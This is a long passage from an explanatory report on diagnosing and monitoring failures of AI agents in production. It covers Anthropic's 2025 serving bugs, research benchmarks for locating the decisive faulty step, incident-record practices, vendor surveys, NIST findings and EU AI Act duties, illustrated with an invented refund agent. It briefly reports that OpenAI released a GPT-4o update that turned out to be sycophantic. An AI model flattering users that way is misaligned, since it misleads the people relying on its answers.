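The routing error came from preparations for a version of Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once. From 5 August, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went by mistake to the servers set up for that version. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, the spreading of requests across servers, sent more short requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Routing was "sticky", so if one message went to the wrong server, the user's next message would probably go there too.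 Some people therefore got bad replies repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message misrouted.

A bisection based on the number of complaints might well have identified the load-balancing change as the cause. Reversing that change would have cut the misrouted share from 16% to about 0.8%, which would have looked like a fix but left the original error in place.

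The token corruption was more distinctive. A wrong setting on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic rolled back the change eight days after deploying it and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

The compiler fault was the hardest to understand. To choose each token, the software ranks the candidates by probability, dividing the work among many chips. Claude's models computed these probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two parts of the calculation could then produce different results for which token was most probable, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from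 the list. Anthropic had noticed the missing token in December 2024, in replies at temperature zero, and had added a workaround.

In August 2025 Anthropic's engineers removed the mismatch between 16 and 32 bits, along with the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had been hiding another fault. The software used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for certain batch sizes and model configurations this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The fault also changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient, and worked with the compiler's developers on a fix.

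Here bisection would have found the August rewrite, which was the right change to roll back. But the faulty method was older, so a team that stopped at the rollback would have kept relying on a workaround without knowing what it did.

### Why the diagnosis took weeks

The first complaints looked like the usual variation in user feedback, and Anthropic did not start investigating until late August. By then the faults overlapped. Each produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, and together they looked like random, inconsistent degradation.

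When faults overlap, engineers also can't reliably test a repair by checking whether the failures stop. Suppose three faults ruin 6%, 3% and 1% of replies. Fully fixing the 3% fault still leaves 7% of replies bad, so an engineer might conclude that the repair failed and undo it. If a new fault starts on the same day, even a good repair may appear to do nothing. Comparing failure rates across hardware, platforms and models helps, because a fault on one kind of chip can't cause bad replies from another.

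Anthropic had benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases, but none caught the problem in time. One reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the final answer can miss them. The company admits it relied too much on noisy evaluations. It has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of its software, and it decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. Testing live systems matters for the routing error because the servers involved were faulty only for requests misrouted to them.

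Privacy rules also slowed the work. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't reported, so they often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a fault. The company plans to build better tools for investigating reported problems while keeping that protection. It also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately suspected a standard load-balancing change. The account is Anthropic's own, and it gives the share of requests affected but not how much worse the replies were.

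### The decisive step

To explain one bad conversation, an engineer has to identify the component and step that caused the run to fail, which is called failure attribution. There is often no error message to start from, as *MAESTRO* (2026) found in multi-agent systems.

A visible error, if there is one, may appear long after the mistake that caused it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. Its later attempts to recover look much worse than the click. The paper calls this "downstream contamination", because later steps inherit the earlier mistake and can show stronger signs of failure.

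Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give the standard definition of a decisive step. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action at step *t* with a correct one, keep everything before it, and adjust everything after it to follow correctly. Call the result τ⁽ᵗ⁾. Step *t* is decisive if the correction turns failure into success:

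*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts.

Suppose the shop has added a second agent that checks refund decisions. In one run:

1. The search returns the old 30-day policy.
2. The agent approves a refund 19 days after delivery.
3. The checking agent approves the decision without looking at the policy's date.
4. The payment goes out.

Under the definition, the decisive step is the search, because finding the current 14-day policy would have led to a refusal. The payment is the first step that does visible harm.

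Other researchers would blame a different step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later component is meant to catch a mistake, failure isn't inevitable until that component misses it, so this approach would choose step 3. Read literally, however, the paper's formal definition would point to step 4, since an agent could in principle notice the old date at any moment before the money moves. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) chooses the failure that best explains the bad outcome, which is often a late step such as a check or a submission.

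All three answers are defensible, but they suggest different repairs, such as fixing the document store if the search is blamed or rewriting the checker's instructions if the checker is. The standard definition also tends to identify early mistakes as the cause, because it assumes that everything after the correction goes right. This may be why annotators who applied it usually marked the first mistake, as Bi and colleagues observed.

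### How well people and models find the step

Zhang and colleagues used their definition to build Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, and one, Magentic-One, was designed by hand. Three experts spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, labelling the agent and step responsible. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

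The researchers then had language models search the records in three ways: reading the whole record at once, reading it step by step until they saw a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. The last method resembles bisection but lacks its main strength, because the model guesses which half is bad instead of running a test. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% for identifying the step.

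Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several by prompting them directly. On the short runs from algorithm-built systems, GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step responsible for the failure 52.4% of the time and Claude Opus 5 50.8%. On the longer Magentic-One runs, the best score was 39.3%, by Claude Opus 4.8. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 runs, so the order of the models means little, but exact diagnosis is still unreliable.

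Sometimes it is enough to know what kind of failure occurred. In 2025 Cemri and colleagues published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which divides failures into 14 types. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes its three broad categories:

| Category | What goes wrong | How it might look at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent breaks its task or role instructions, or has no rule for when to stop | The agent keeps looking up the same order |
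| Misalignment between agents | Agents lose the conversation, drift off the task or ignore each other | The payment agent ignores a refusal |
| Task verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check is wrong | The checking agent never opens the policy |

According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the MAST dataset contains 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks, labelled by a language model. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that this model's labels were 94% accurate against experts' labels, with a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A team can use the failure categories to decide whether to work on its instructions, handoffs or checks, but the categories don't locate the mistake. Bi and colleagues left MAST out of their tests because it has no labels for steps.

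### What the record has to contain

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it had read. If the refund run were recorded this way, an engineer would see the decision "19 days is within the 30-day window" but not the document the agent had used, so they couldn't tell whether the search had returned the wrong policy or the agent had misread the right one. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed from outputs alone.

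The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failures, with the full inputs and outputs of every step, the system's design, and an environment for rerunning the system. It covers two multi-agent systems and one coding agent, whose planning and tool-use modules count as components. The main tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, which could navigate the trace and select which steps to open. It also had the correct answer to each task, or the result of the code tests.

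| What the model could use | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system design | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The full trace nearly doubled the score for identifying the faulty step but helped less with identifying the faulty component. An engineer can often guess the component from its role, but needs to know what the component had read to tell which of its 20 actions was the mistake. When the right answer to the task was not provided, as is usual with live traffic, the full-trace scores fell to 59.1% and 26.1%.

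Early mistakes were especially hard to find. In Magentic-One's runs, accuracy was 8% when the decisive step came in the first third and 52% when it came in the last third. The agent may plan badly at the start and then explore for a long time before anything looks wrong.

The experts didn't always agree either. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between the experts' initial, independent labels with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. Some of the model's "errors" may therefore be reasonable alternative readings, though the experts agreed on one label for each run after discussion. A score of 30% is too low for expert disagreement to explain most of the gap.

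*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested more directly which parts of a trace matter. In its artificial workflows, a chain of components has to update record A. To plant a fault, the researchers make one component pick a reference that is valid but belongs to record B. Nothing fails at that point. Several steps later, another component looks up the reference, the update succeeds on record B, and the final check finds the wrong result. Zhu and Pu gave five recent models 312 traces, 216 of them faulty, and hid different fields each time.

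With full records, the models detected nearly every fault and found its origin 33.8% (Qwen 3.7 Max) to 97.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5) of the time. With only a basic set of fields compatible with OpenTelemetry or OpenInference, detection stayed almost perfect, but no model found the origin more than 0.5% of the time. About 99% of the answers instead named the later update to the wrong record, so a shop with only these basic records would probably look for the cause in the wrong place.

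Hiding the content of the decisions, here the chosen reference, reduced every model's score for finding the origin to zero. This is partly due to the test's design, which paired faulty traces that had different origins. Without that content, the two records in a pair were identical, so no method could have found more than half the origins. Removing the table that shows which record each reference belongs to lowered scores by 19 to 80 points. But four of the five models scored as well or better without the details of tool calls and state changes, perhaps because those details drew attention to later steps.

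Zhu and Pu used the same cautious selection of fields for both standards and left out message content, which both can carry if a team switches it on, so the 0.5% does not show how good the standards themselves are. The planted faults were also unusually clear-cut. When the same models were given TraceElephant's natural failures, with long inputs shortened, they found the decisive step only 9.6% to 24.3% of the time, and they never found it without the message content.

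An incomplete record can also lead a model to name a cause the evidence doesn't support. In another test, Zhu and Pu gave models records that fitted two origins equally well and told them to say so when the evidence was insufficient. On the more detailed records, Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin 12.5% of the time, GPT-5.5 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max every time. Telling the models to rule out the alternatives before naming an origin reduced the rate to zero for Opus 5 and 38.9% for GPT-5.5, but had no effect on the other two. The shop's diagnostic form should include "unresolved" as an answer, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats as the correct verdict when the evidence can't distinguish between the plausible causes.

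### Separating the origin from its consequences

Much recent work tries to stop models from picking the most conspicuous step as the cause. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces how information passes through a run. A model first writes down how the task should go, without seeing the agent's intermediate steps, so that the agent's faulty reasoning can't mislead it. It then labels each link between suspicious steps by whether the later step builds on the earlier one, corrects it or introduces a new error. In the refund run, the agent's approval builds on the wrong document, so the search remains the most likely cause. The method rules out mistakes that a later step corrected or whose results nothing used.

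With the same small model on the Who&When runs, FALAT found the exact step in 42.0% of the short runs and 22.2% of the long ones, compared with 27.0% and 13.8% for an earlier method. A near miss can also save reading time, and on the long runs FALAT came within five steps of the labelled one in 43% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a failure comes from a few identifiable steps, which may be wrong when several small errors interact.

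AgentScope, the tool built by Bi and colleagues, checks a run against rules for ten types of failure. One rule requires each action to match the purpose given in the step before. The rules need judgment, so a language model decides whether a step breaks them. The tool records every violation with its evidence, then chooses the one that best explains the outcome. On 303 runs with planted failures, it found the exact step 28% to 35% of the time, while simple prompting never exceeded 18%. On Who&When, its advantage largely disappeared with GPT-5.1. Bi and colleagues found that many of its answers there were later steps in the same chain of errors as the labelled step, so part of the disagreement was about which step in the chain to count as the cause.

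In a live product, customer complaints can also help trace a failure. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that assumes a setting is 40 without checking, uses the figure in a calculation and presents a wrong result. The user objects that the configuration says 42. The paper's method works backwards from the objection to separate the step that introduced the 40 from those that repeated it. In a test on 50 telecommunications runs where a complaint could have several causes, the method found on average 36% of the labelled causes, more than simpler methods did. However, only 20% of the steps it named were real causes, compared with 23% for the simpler methods.

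Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to pick out the faulty step from the diagnosing model's internal activity. On the short Who&When runs, one small Qwen model named the right step at most 14.3% of the time when asked, but a probe on the same model found it 47.6% of the time. They conclude that models hold information about the failure that they don't express. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the probe was trained on labelled failures and the prompted model was not. No probe beat the best large commercial model the team prompted. Teams that rent their model also can't use probes, because they can't access its internal activity.

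Scores from different datasets can't show which of these methods is best. Who&When usually labels the first mistake, TraceElephant allows for later chances to recover, AgentScope's test runs contain planted faults, and the telecommunications runs can have several correct answers. A team choosing a method would learn more by deciding which kind of step it wants to find, then trying two of the methods on 30 of its own failures.

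### Rerunning from the suspected step

Counterfactual replay is the most direct way to test whether a suspected step caused the failure. The engineer restores the run to just before that step, corrects the step, and lets the agent continue. In the kettle case, the engineer would replace the old policy with the current one and see whether the agent now refuses the refund. Tool results raise the same problems here as in a replay before release.

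Random variation makes the result harder to interpret. If the agent gets this case right 70% of the time anyway, a single successful replay is weak evidence that the correction worked. The engineer also needs to rerun from the same point without the correction, as a control.

| Case | Successes without the correction | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fails occasionally | 14 out of 20 | 19 out of 20 |
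| Always fails | 0 out of 20 | 19 out of 20 |

In these invented results, the second case is clear. In the first, a difference at least that large would appear about 9% of the time even if the correction did nothing. Engineers find occasional failures the hardest to explain by reading, and these failures also take the most replays to test.

Variation between runs can also help identify the cause. Chen and colleagues mention a method called FAMAS that reruns a failed task many times and compares the traces, an idea borrowed from conventional debugging. If the agent retrieves the old policy in all nine failed runs and none of the 11 successful ones, the engineer has strong reason to suspect that retrieval caused the failures, without correcting anything.

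Most of the newer methods don't rerun the agent, which avoids the cost. FALAT has a model judge whether a correction would have made the run succeed, and SIRCA removes the suspected step from a diagram of the run and estimates how many paths to the complaint are left. Both results are predictions about what the agent would do, and they can be wrong.

Chen and colleagues did rerun their systems, but only briefly. For up to three suspected steps, they altered the input to steer the agent away from the mistake and watched the next three steps, because longer replays introduced too much unrelated variation. The replay therefore shows whether the agent's behaviour improves over those next few steps, not whether the task would have succeeded. It raised accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure by three percentage points, or about seven more failures traced correctly out of 220.

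### When the decisive step is not the cause to fix

Chen and colleagues give another reason for the short replays. Many of the failures came from the design of the system, so even a correct intervention at the right step might not have saved the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* likewise warns that a failure is sometimes not an agent's fault. In one of its examples, a planner relies on an outdated document and produces a plausible but wrong plan, another agent carries out the plan faithfully, and an adequate checker notices the error too late. Fixing the cause would mean updating the document, not telling the planner to be more careful.

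The bugs in Claude's servers show the same difficulty. If the compiler fault made Claude drop the right token while writing a program, a perfect attribution tool would identify the step where the program went wrong. But no edit to the agent's prompt or tools could fix the compiler, and an engineer at a company that pays to use Claude could not see it. A pattern across many runs would be more useful, such as failures that occur with one model or cloud service but not another.

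In the refund case, the decisive step was the search, which worked correctly but returned an old policy that somebody had left in the document store. If all 12 wrong refunds have the same decisive step, adding a warning to the prompt might prevent another, but the shop would still need to find out why uploading the new policy didn't remove the old one, and who was responsible for removing it.

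## How organisations connect failures, causes and fixes

A trace can show that the agent read an old policy, but not why the policy was still stored or whether removing it solved the problem. To answer those questions, the shop needs several other records, kept by different people, and links between them.

### The chain of records

The refund fault might leave the following records (the details are invented).

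| Record | What it contains | What the shop can't answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Report | On 16 November a reviewer flags a refund for a kettle delivered 19 days earlier | Whether anyone noticed the failure, and when |
| Trace | The search returned edition 6 of the policy, with the 30-day window | Whether the agent read the wrong policy or misread the right one |
| System version | The model, prompt, harness, tools and policy documents in use at the time | Whether a rerun tests the system the customer used |
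| Recent changes | The returns team uploaded edition 7 on 2 November | What happened shortly before the failures began |
| Confirmed cause | The upload script never deletes old editions, and the agent refuses the refund in 19 of 20 reruns without edition 6 | Whether the suspected cause really produces the failure |
| Fix | The script now replaces the old edition | Who changed what, and how to undo it |
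| Regression test | The 12 conversations, plus a check that the store holds only one refund policy | Whether a later change brings the fault back |
| Check after release | Two weeks without a run that used edition 6, and no late refunds in 200 newly reviewed conversations | Whether the fix worked for customers |

The report came from a reviewer because few customers complain about money they weren't owed. For other failures it would usually be a complaint.

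Each record needs an identifier that leads to the next. The reviewer's note identifies the conversation, the conversation's trace records the system version, and the version can be looked up in the change log. The fix and the test both carry the incident's number, so an engineer who does not understand the test two years later can find out why it exists before deciding whether to delete it.

If the shop has each of the eight records for 90% of its failures, and the gaps are independent, it has all eight for only 43% (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). Sampling can make this much worse, because a shop that keeps a random tenth of its traces will have no trace for nine out of ten reports. If privacy rules allow, it could instead keep every trace for a month and then delete those that nobody has reported.

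Recording the system version requires more than the code's version number, which doesn't cover the prompt, the settings or the policy documents. At the start of each run, the harness can list these along with the code version, compute a hash of the list and record the hash in the trace. Two runs with the same hash used the same system, unless the supplier changed a rented model without renaming it.

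The last record contains two checks because each covers a weakness in the other. The search for edition 6 covers every run but can detect only this cause. The review of 200 conversations could reveal late refunds with another cause, but finding no late refunds there is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5% (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That is well below the original 6%, so the fix clearly helped.

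### Keeping the chain intact

A score can fall for weeks if nobody is responsible for responding to it. Each quality measure needs a named owner who decides what counts as a failure, sets the limit that triggers action and approves changes to the grader. At the shop, the head of returns might own refund accuracy, and an engineer might own response time. The policy store needs an owner too, because the old edition stayed in it while everyone assumed that the upload had replaced it.

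The change log should cover everything that can alter the agent's behaviour, including prompts, settings, documents, tool definitions and traffic routing. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, based on telemetry from more than a thousand of its customers, warns that changes to a model, prompt or retrieval system can shift failure rates without an obvious code change. Each entry should record when the change reached customers, which may be days after someone approved it. The log should also include changes to the grader.

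When complaints about Claude jumped in August 2025, Anthropic had no clear way to connect them with recent changes. This is good evidence that being unable to connect complaints with changes can delay a diagnosis, but it doesn't show that a log of changes would have been enough. A large company makes many changes a day, and its engineers also need to know which share of traffic each one affected.

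Severity levels set how quickly people should respond to an incident. Scales written for outages tend to count the users who can't reach the service, and by that measure the refund fault was not an incident. The shop could write a scale that covers both outages and faults like this one.

| Level | Outage | Bad behaviour | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No customer can reach the agent | The agent reveals other customers' addresses | Wake the engineer on call and switch the agent off if necessary |
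| 2 | Refund payments fail | 6% of conversations end in a wrong refund | Roll back or require human approval the same day |
| 3 | Replies take a few seconds longer | The agent greets customers twice | Fix during normal work |

At 10,000 conversations a day and £39 a refund, the 6% fault would cost the shop £23,400 a day, more than many outages.

An on-call engineer can restart a server without knowing the shop's refund policy, but without that knowledge may not be able to tell whether an odd decision by the agent is wrong. The shop therefore needs someone on the returns team whom the engineer can reach, and written instructions on who may switch the agent off and what customers get instead. Organisations often lack these arrangements. Participants in the workshops that informed Rao and colleagues' report described uncertainty about what to do once monitoring detects an anomaly.

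Blameless postmortems need some adjustment for agents. Blaming the model can end an inquiry as early as blaming a careless person does, and it leaves the upload script unchanged. Every action in the postmortem should have an owner and a date. An action like "Improve document handling" can stay open forever, but if the returns team agrees to change the script by 20 November, everyone can check whether it met the deadline.

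Someone should also check later whether the corrective actions worked. After its 2025 faults, Anthropic decided to evaluate quality continuously on its live systems, but in March 2026 user complaints again prompted an investigation, this time into Claude Code. The later faults were in the product around the model, so the new evaluations may have worked as intended and still missed them.

Domain experts are the most likely to recognise a plausible but wrong answer. *Production is the New Prototype* (2026), conference notes by the software consultancy 8th Light, describes how the financial company Chime changed the role of its compliance staff. They used to explain the rules at the start of a project and approve or block the result at the end, and a block restarted the development cycle. Now they help write the evaluations, so engineers learn within hours whether a version breaks a rule. The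 account comes from a Chime speaker and gives no figures on errors or delays.

Experts' time is the main constraint. LangChain, which sells tools for building and monitoring agents, estimates in *Evaluating AI Agents at the Run, Trace, and Thread Level* (2026) that a person can properly review 50 to 100 traces an hour. At that speed, reading all the shop's conversations would take 100 to 200 hours a day, but a 1% sample would take one or two. LangChain suggests sending experts the traces that scored badly, involved high stakes or drew a complaint. The shop should also send some random traces to catch failures that the grader misses.

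Finally, someone needs the authority to stop a release that seems wrong, even when its scores look good. OpenAI overruled testers' doubts when it released the GPT-4o update that turned out to be sycophantic. A team can find out how often such doubts are right by recording every objection and what happened afterwards. If 15 of 20 objections led the team to a real fault, the authority is valuable, but if only one did, the team may want to require a quick evaluation before each delay.

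The evidence for these practices is uneven. Traces have the best experimental support, because a full trace nearly doubled a model's success at finding the faulty step in Chen and colleagues' tests. Inngest's *2026 durable execution benchmark report* (2026), a vendor's survey of 130 engineers, reports that the choice of observability tools correlates with recovery time in incidents that affect customers. The tools may not be the cause, since well-staffed teams may both buy better tools and fix faults faster. The evidence for named owners, compliance staff who write evaluations, and severity levels that cover behaviour comes from testimony and from incidents where one of these was missing. Google's advice on postmortems comes from its own long experience, not from a controlled comparison. Still, the practices need few resources and the reasoning behind them is sound, so a team needn't wait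 for an experiment before adopting them.

### What teams do

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), first released in December 2025, is the most detailed study of how teams check agents in real use. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in production and six running pilots. They also received 306 responses to a 47-question online survey and based their main results on the 86 about agents in production or pilot use.

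According to the paper's abstract, 74% of the agents "depend primarily on human evaluation". But only 31 people answered that question, and they could choose several methods, so the figure shows only that 23 of them used human evaluation, which may not have been their main method. Even if the respondents were typical of all such teams, a sample this small gives a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 86%. Model graders came second at 52% and rules in code third at 42%.

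The interviews are better evidence that people remain central. Every interviewed team that used a model grader combined it with human review. In some of these teams, experts reviewed the answers that the grader had graded with low confidence and a random sample of the rest. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Of the five that had built one, four used existing material such as logs and support tickets, and one started from scratch with expert labels. Building a benchmark could take months in regulated fields, where little data is public. One insurance team learned about mistakes only from their consequences, such as financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

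So much human checking is feasible partly because the agents work within tight limits. In the survey, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 52% mainly served the company's own employees. A shop with 10,000 customer conversations a day would pay far more to have people approve every action.

Pan and colleagues recruited participants through their own networks, professional events and an online course, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The data are also more than a year old, and agents can now work for much longer without help.

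Companies that sell monitoring tools have run larger or newer surveys, but their respondents may be unusually interested in monitoring. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, 89% of organisations had some form of observability for their agents, and 62% could inspect individual steps and tool calls. Among those with agents in production, the figures were 94% and 71.5%. Offline evaluations were less common, at 52.4% of organisations, and LangChain gives 37% for online evaluations.

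These figures imply that at least 37% of the organisations (89% minus 52%) could observe their agents but didn't test them on stored cases. Tracing is easier to adopt because a team can switch it on with a library, whereas evaluation requires someone to decide what a good answer is. Evaluation may be catching up. An earlier survey, LangChain's *State of AI Agents*, reported offline evaluation at 39.8% and online evaluation at 32.5%, although differences in respondents or questions could explain much of the increase.

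Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), another vendor survey, found that 63% of enterprises planned to improve observability and evaluation within a year. It also found that 70% of regulated enterprises changed the software behind their agents at least every three months, compared with 41% of unregulated ones. A system that changes every three months may have changed twice by the time an engineer investigates a six-month-old complaint.

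### Barriers to monitoring

NIST AI 800-4 (Rao and colleagues, March 2026) looks at why monitoring is hard. It draws on three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers, starting from 23 and adding others through citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme and grouped monitoring into six categories.

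| Category | What the shop might ask |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the agent still make correct refund decisions? |
| Operations | Are its servers and tools available? |
| Human factors | Do customers understand its replies? |
| Security | Can an attacker talk it into making a payment? |
| Compliance | Does it follow consumer and privacy law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it wrongly refuse some groups more often than others? |

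Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while security took up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected how people and AI systems affect each other.

Many of the barriers were organisational. Companies face pressure to release quickly, and one participant said customers had to want monitoring before anyone would pay to build it. Long agent runs are expensive to check, and human review adds to the cost. Administrative rules can also discourage monitoring. One participant described waiting months for approval of field studies that were exempt from full ethical review. Employers struggle to hire or train people with the right skills, and a team without those skills may choose the wrong measures and become overconfident in the results.

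Sharing information was another problem, because companies have little reason to publicise their failures and much of the useful information is proprietary. Participants also weren't sure where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security flaw. Public incident databases each use their own criteria, and participants felt that incident monitoring relied too heavily on news coverage. A fault like the shop's would probably never appear in these databases.

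The report records what experts said and wrote, so it can't show how common each barrier is or which ones do the most damage. Its participants also had an interest in the subject. It is most useful as a checklist, which the shop, for example, might use to discover that it has five measures of functionality and none of security.

### What the supplier and the shop can each see

The shop's records often can't be linked to the supplier's. Rao and colleagues quote a paper saying that developers, hosts and providers "have only partial information" for monitoring after release. For the refund agent, the evidence is divided roughly as follows.

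| Evidence | The shop | The model's supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the refund was correct | Yes | No |
| The prompt, policy text and tool results | Yes | Only what the shop sends, if the contract lets the supplier keep and read it |
| The server and software that handled a request | No | Yes |
| Changes to the model or its serving software | Only if the supplier announces them | Yes |
| Similar failures at other companies | No | Only if those companies report them |

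Suppose a supplier's faulty servers handle 0.8% of requests, as in the early weeks of Anthropic's routing error. Only the supplier can group requests by server, but it needs the shop to tell it which answers were bad. Many suppliers return an identifier with each response. If the shop records these and sends the supplier the identifiers of 20 bad replies, the supplier can look up where each request ran. By chance alone, the expected number from the faulty servers would be 0.16 (20 × 0.008). If 12 came from them, the supplier has found the fault without reading any customer's message.

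A fault is harder to diagnose when the supplier needs to see the text. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. The shop can help by reproducing the fault with an invented customer and order. It should also send the model's name, the request times, and the failure rate before and after the problem began.

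Suppliers don't always reciprocate, as Chauvin and colleagues found when they asked about suspected model changes. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues runs older models alongside newer ones because its prompts and evaluations depend on how a particular model behaves. A contract that requires notice of changes and a contact for quality problems would also help, but a small company has little power to demand one.

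### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these records compulsory for "high-risk" systems. Such systems include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products (Annex I) and AI used for listed purposes such as recruitment or credit scoring (Annex III). The Act calls a company that develops a system and puts it into use under its own name a provider, and an organisation that uses one a deployer. A shop that builds its own agent on a rented model is both a provider and a deployer.

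An ordinary refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, but it probably would if the shop let it assess which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text of an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the high-risk rules. The amendment's recitals, published on EUR-Lex, attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The main duties and dates as of December 2026 are listed below.

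| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it logs events automatically (Article 12) | Provider | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| Keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | Same dates |
| Monitor use and tell the provider about serious incidents (Article 26) | Deployer | Same dates |
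| Agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give (Article 25) | Provider and supplier | Same dates |
| Collect and analyse data on the system's performance in use, following a written plan (Article 72) | Provider | 2 August 2026, though its present effect is unclear |
| Report serious incidents and investigate them (Article 73) | Provider | 2 August 2026, though its present effect is unclear |
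| Track, document and report serious incidents (Article 55) | Supplier of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | 2 August 2025 |

The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats them as binding since August on providers of AI in some of the regulated products. However, the amendment did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems on the market before those rules take effect only if their design changes significantly after that date. Every system now on sale predates those rules, so on a literal reading Articles 72 and 73 do not yet bind anyone. A company with such a system would be unwise to rely on that reading without legal advice.

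The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that also makes providers accountable.

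Fifteen days is short compared with the weeks Anthropic needed to diagnose its serving faults, but the Act lets providers submit an incomplete report first and a full one later. A provider that can find the trace behind a complaint and list recent changes on the first day will have much more to include in the first report.

The postponed Article 25 will require the written agreement between supplier and provider to cover whatever the provider needs to comply with the Act, which could include advance notice of model changes or help with an investigation. Free, open-source components other than general-purpose models are exempt. The Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

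Suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models already have their own reporting duty. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, notes that the European Commission has published a template for these reports and that submitting one is not an admission of wrongdoing. The reasoning resembles the case for blameless postmortems.

Article 73 also forbids a provider from altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes, unless it tells the authorities first. This doesn't clearly rule out an emergency rollback, but a rollback can destroy evidence if nobody has saved the faulty version. A provider that keeps the prompts, settings, documents and code for every version can protect users immediately and still show investigators what went wrong. It can't save a copy of a rented model, so it depends on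 its supplier for that part of the evidence.

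## What carries over from software quality engineering and what does not

The shop has two tests to guard against another round of wrong refunds. The first checks that the store holds only one refund policy, and it gives the same result every time. The second reruns the 12 failed conversations and counts how often the agent refuses the refund. Only the first test meets all the assumptions behind ordinary software testing.

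| Assumption | What happens with the refund agent | Does the software method carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: someone can write down the required behaviour beforehand | The shop can state the 14-day window exactly, but not what makes a refusal considerate | Unchanged for written rules. Fails for the rest, because people partly discover their criteria by reading outputs |
| Oracle: a program can tell right from wrong | Code can check the amount paid, but an explanation needs a grader | Unchanged for payments and records. Elsewhere with statistics added, because graders make mistakes |
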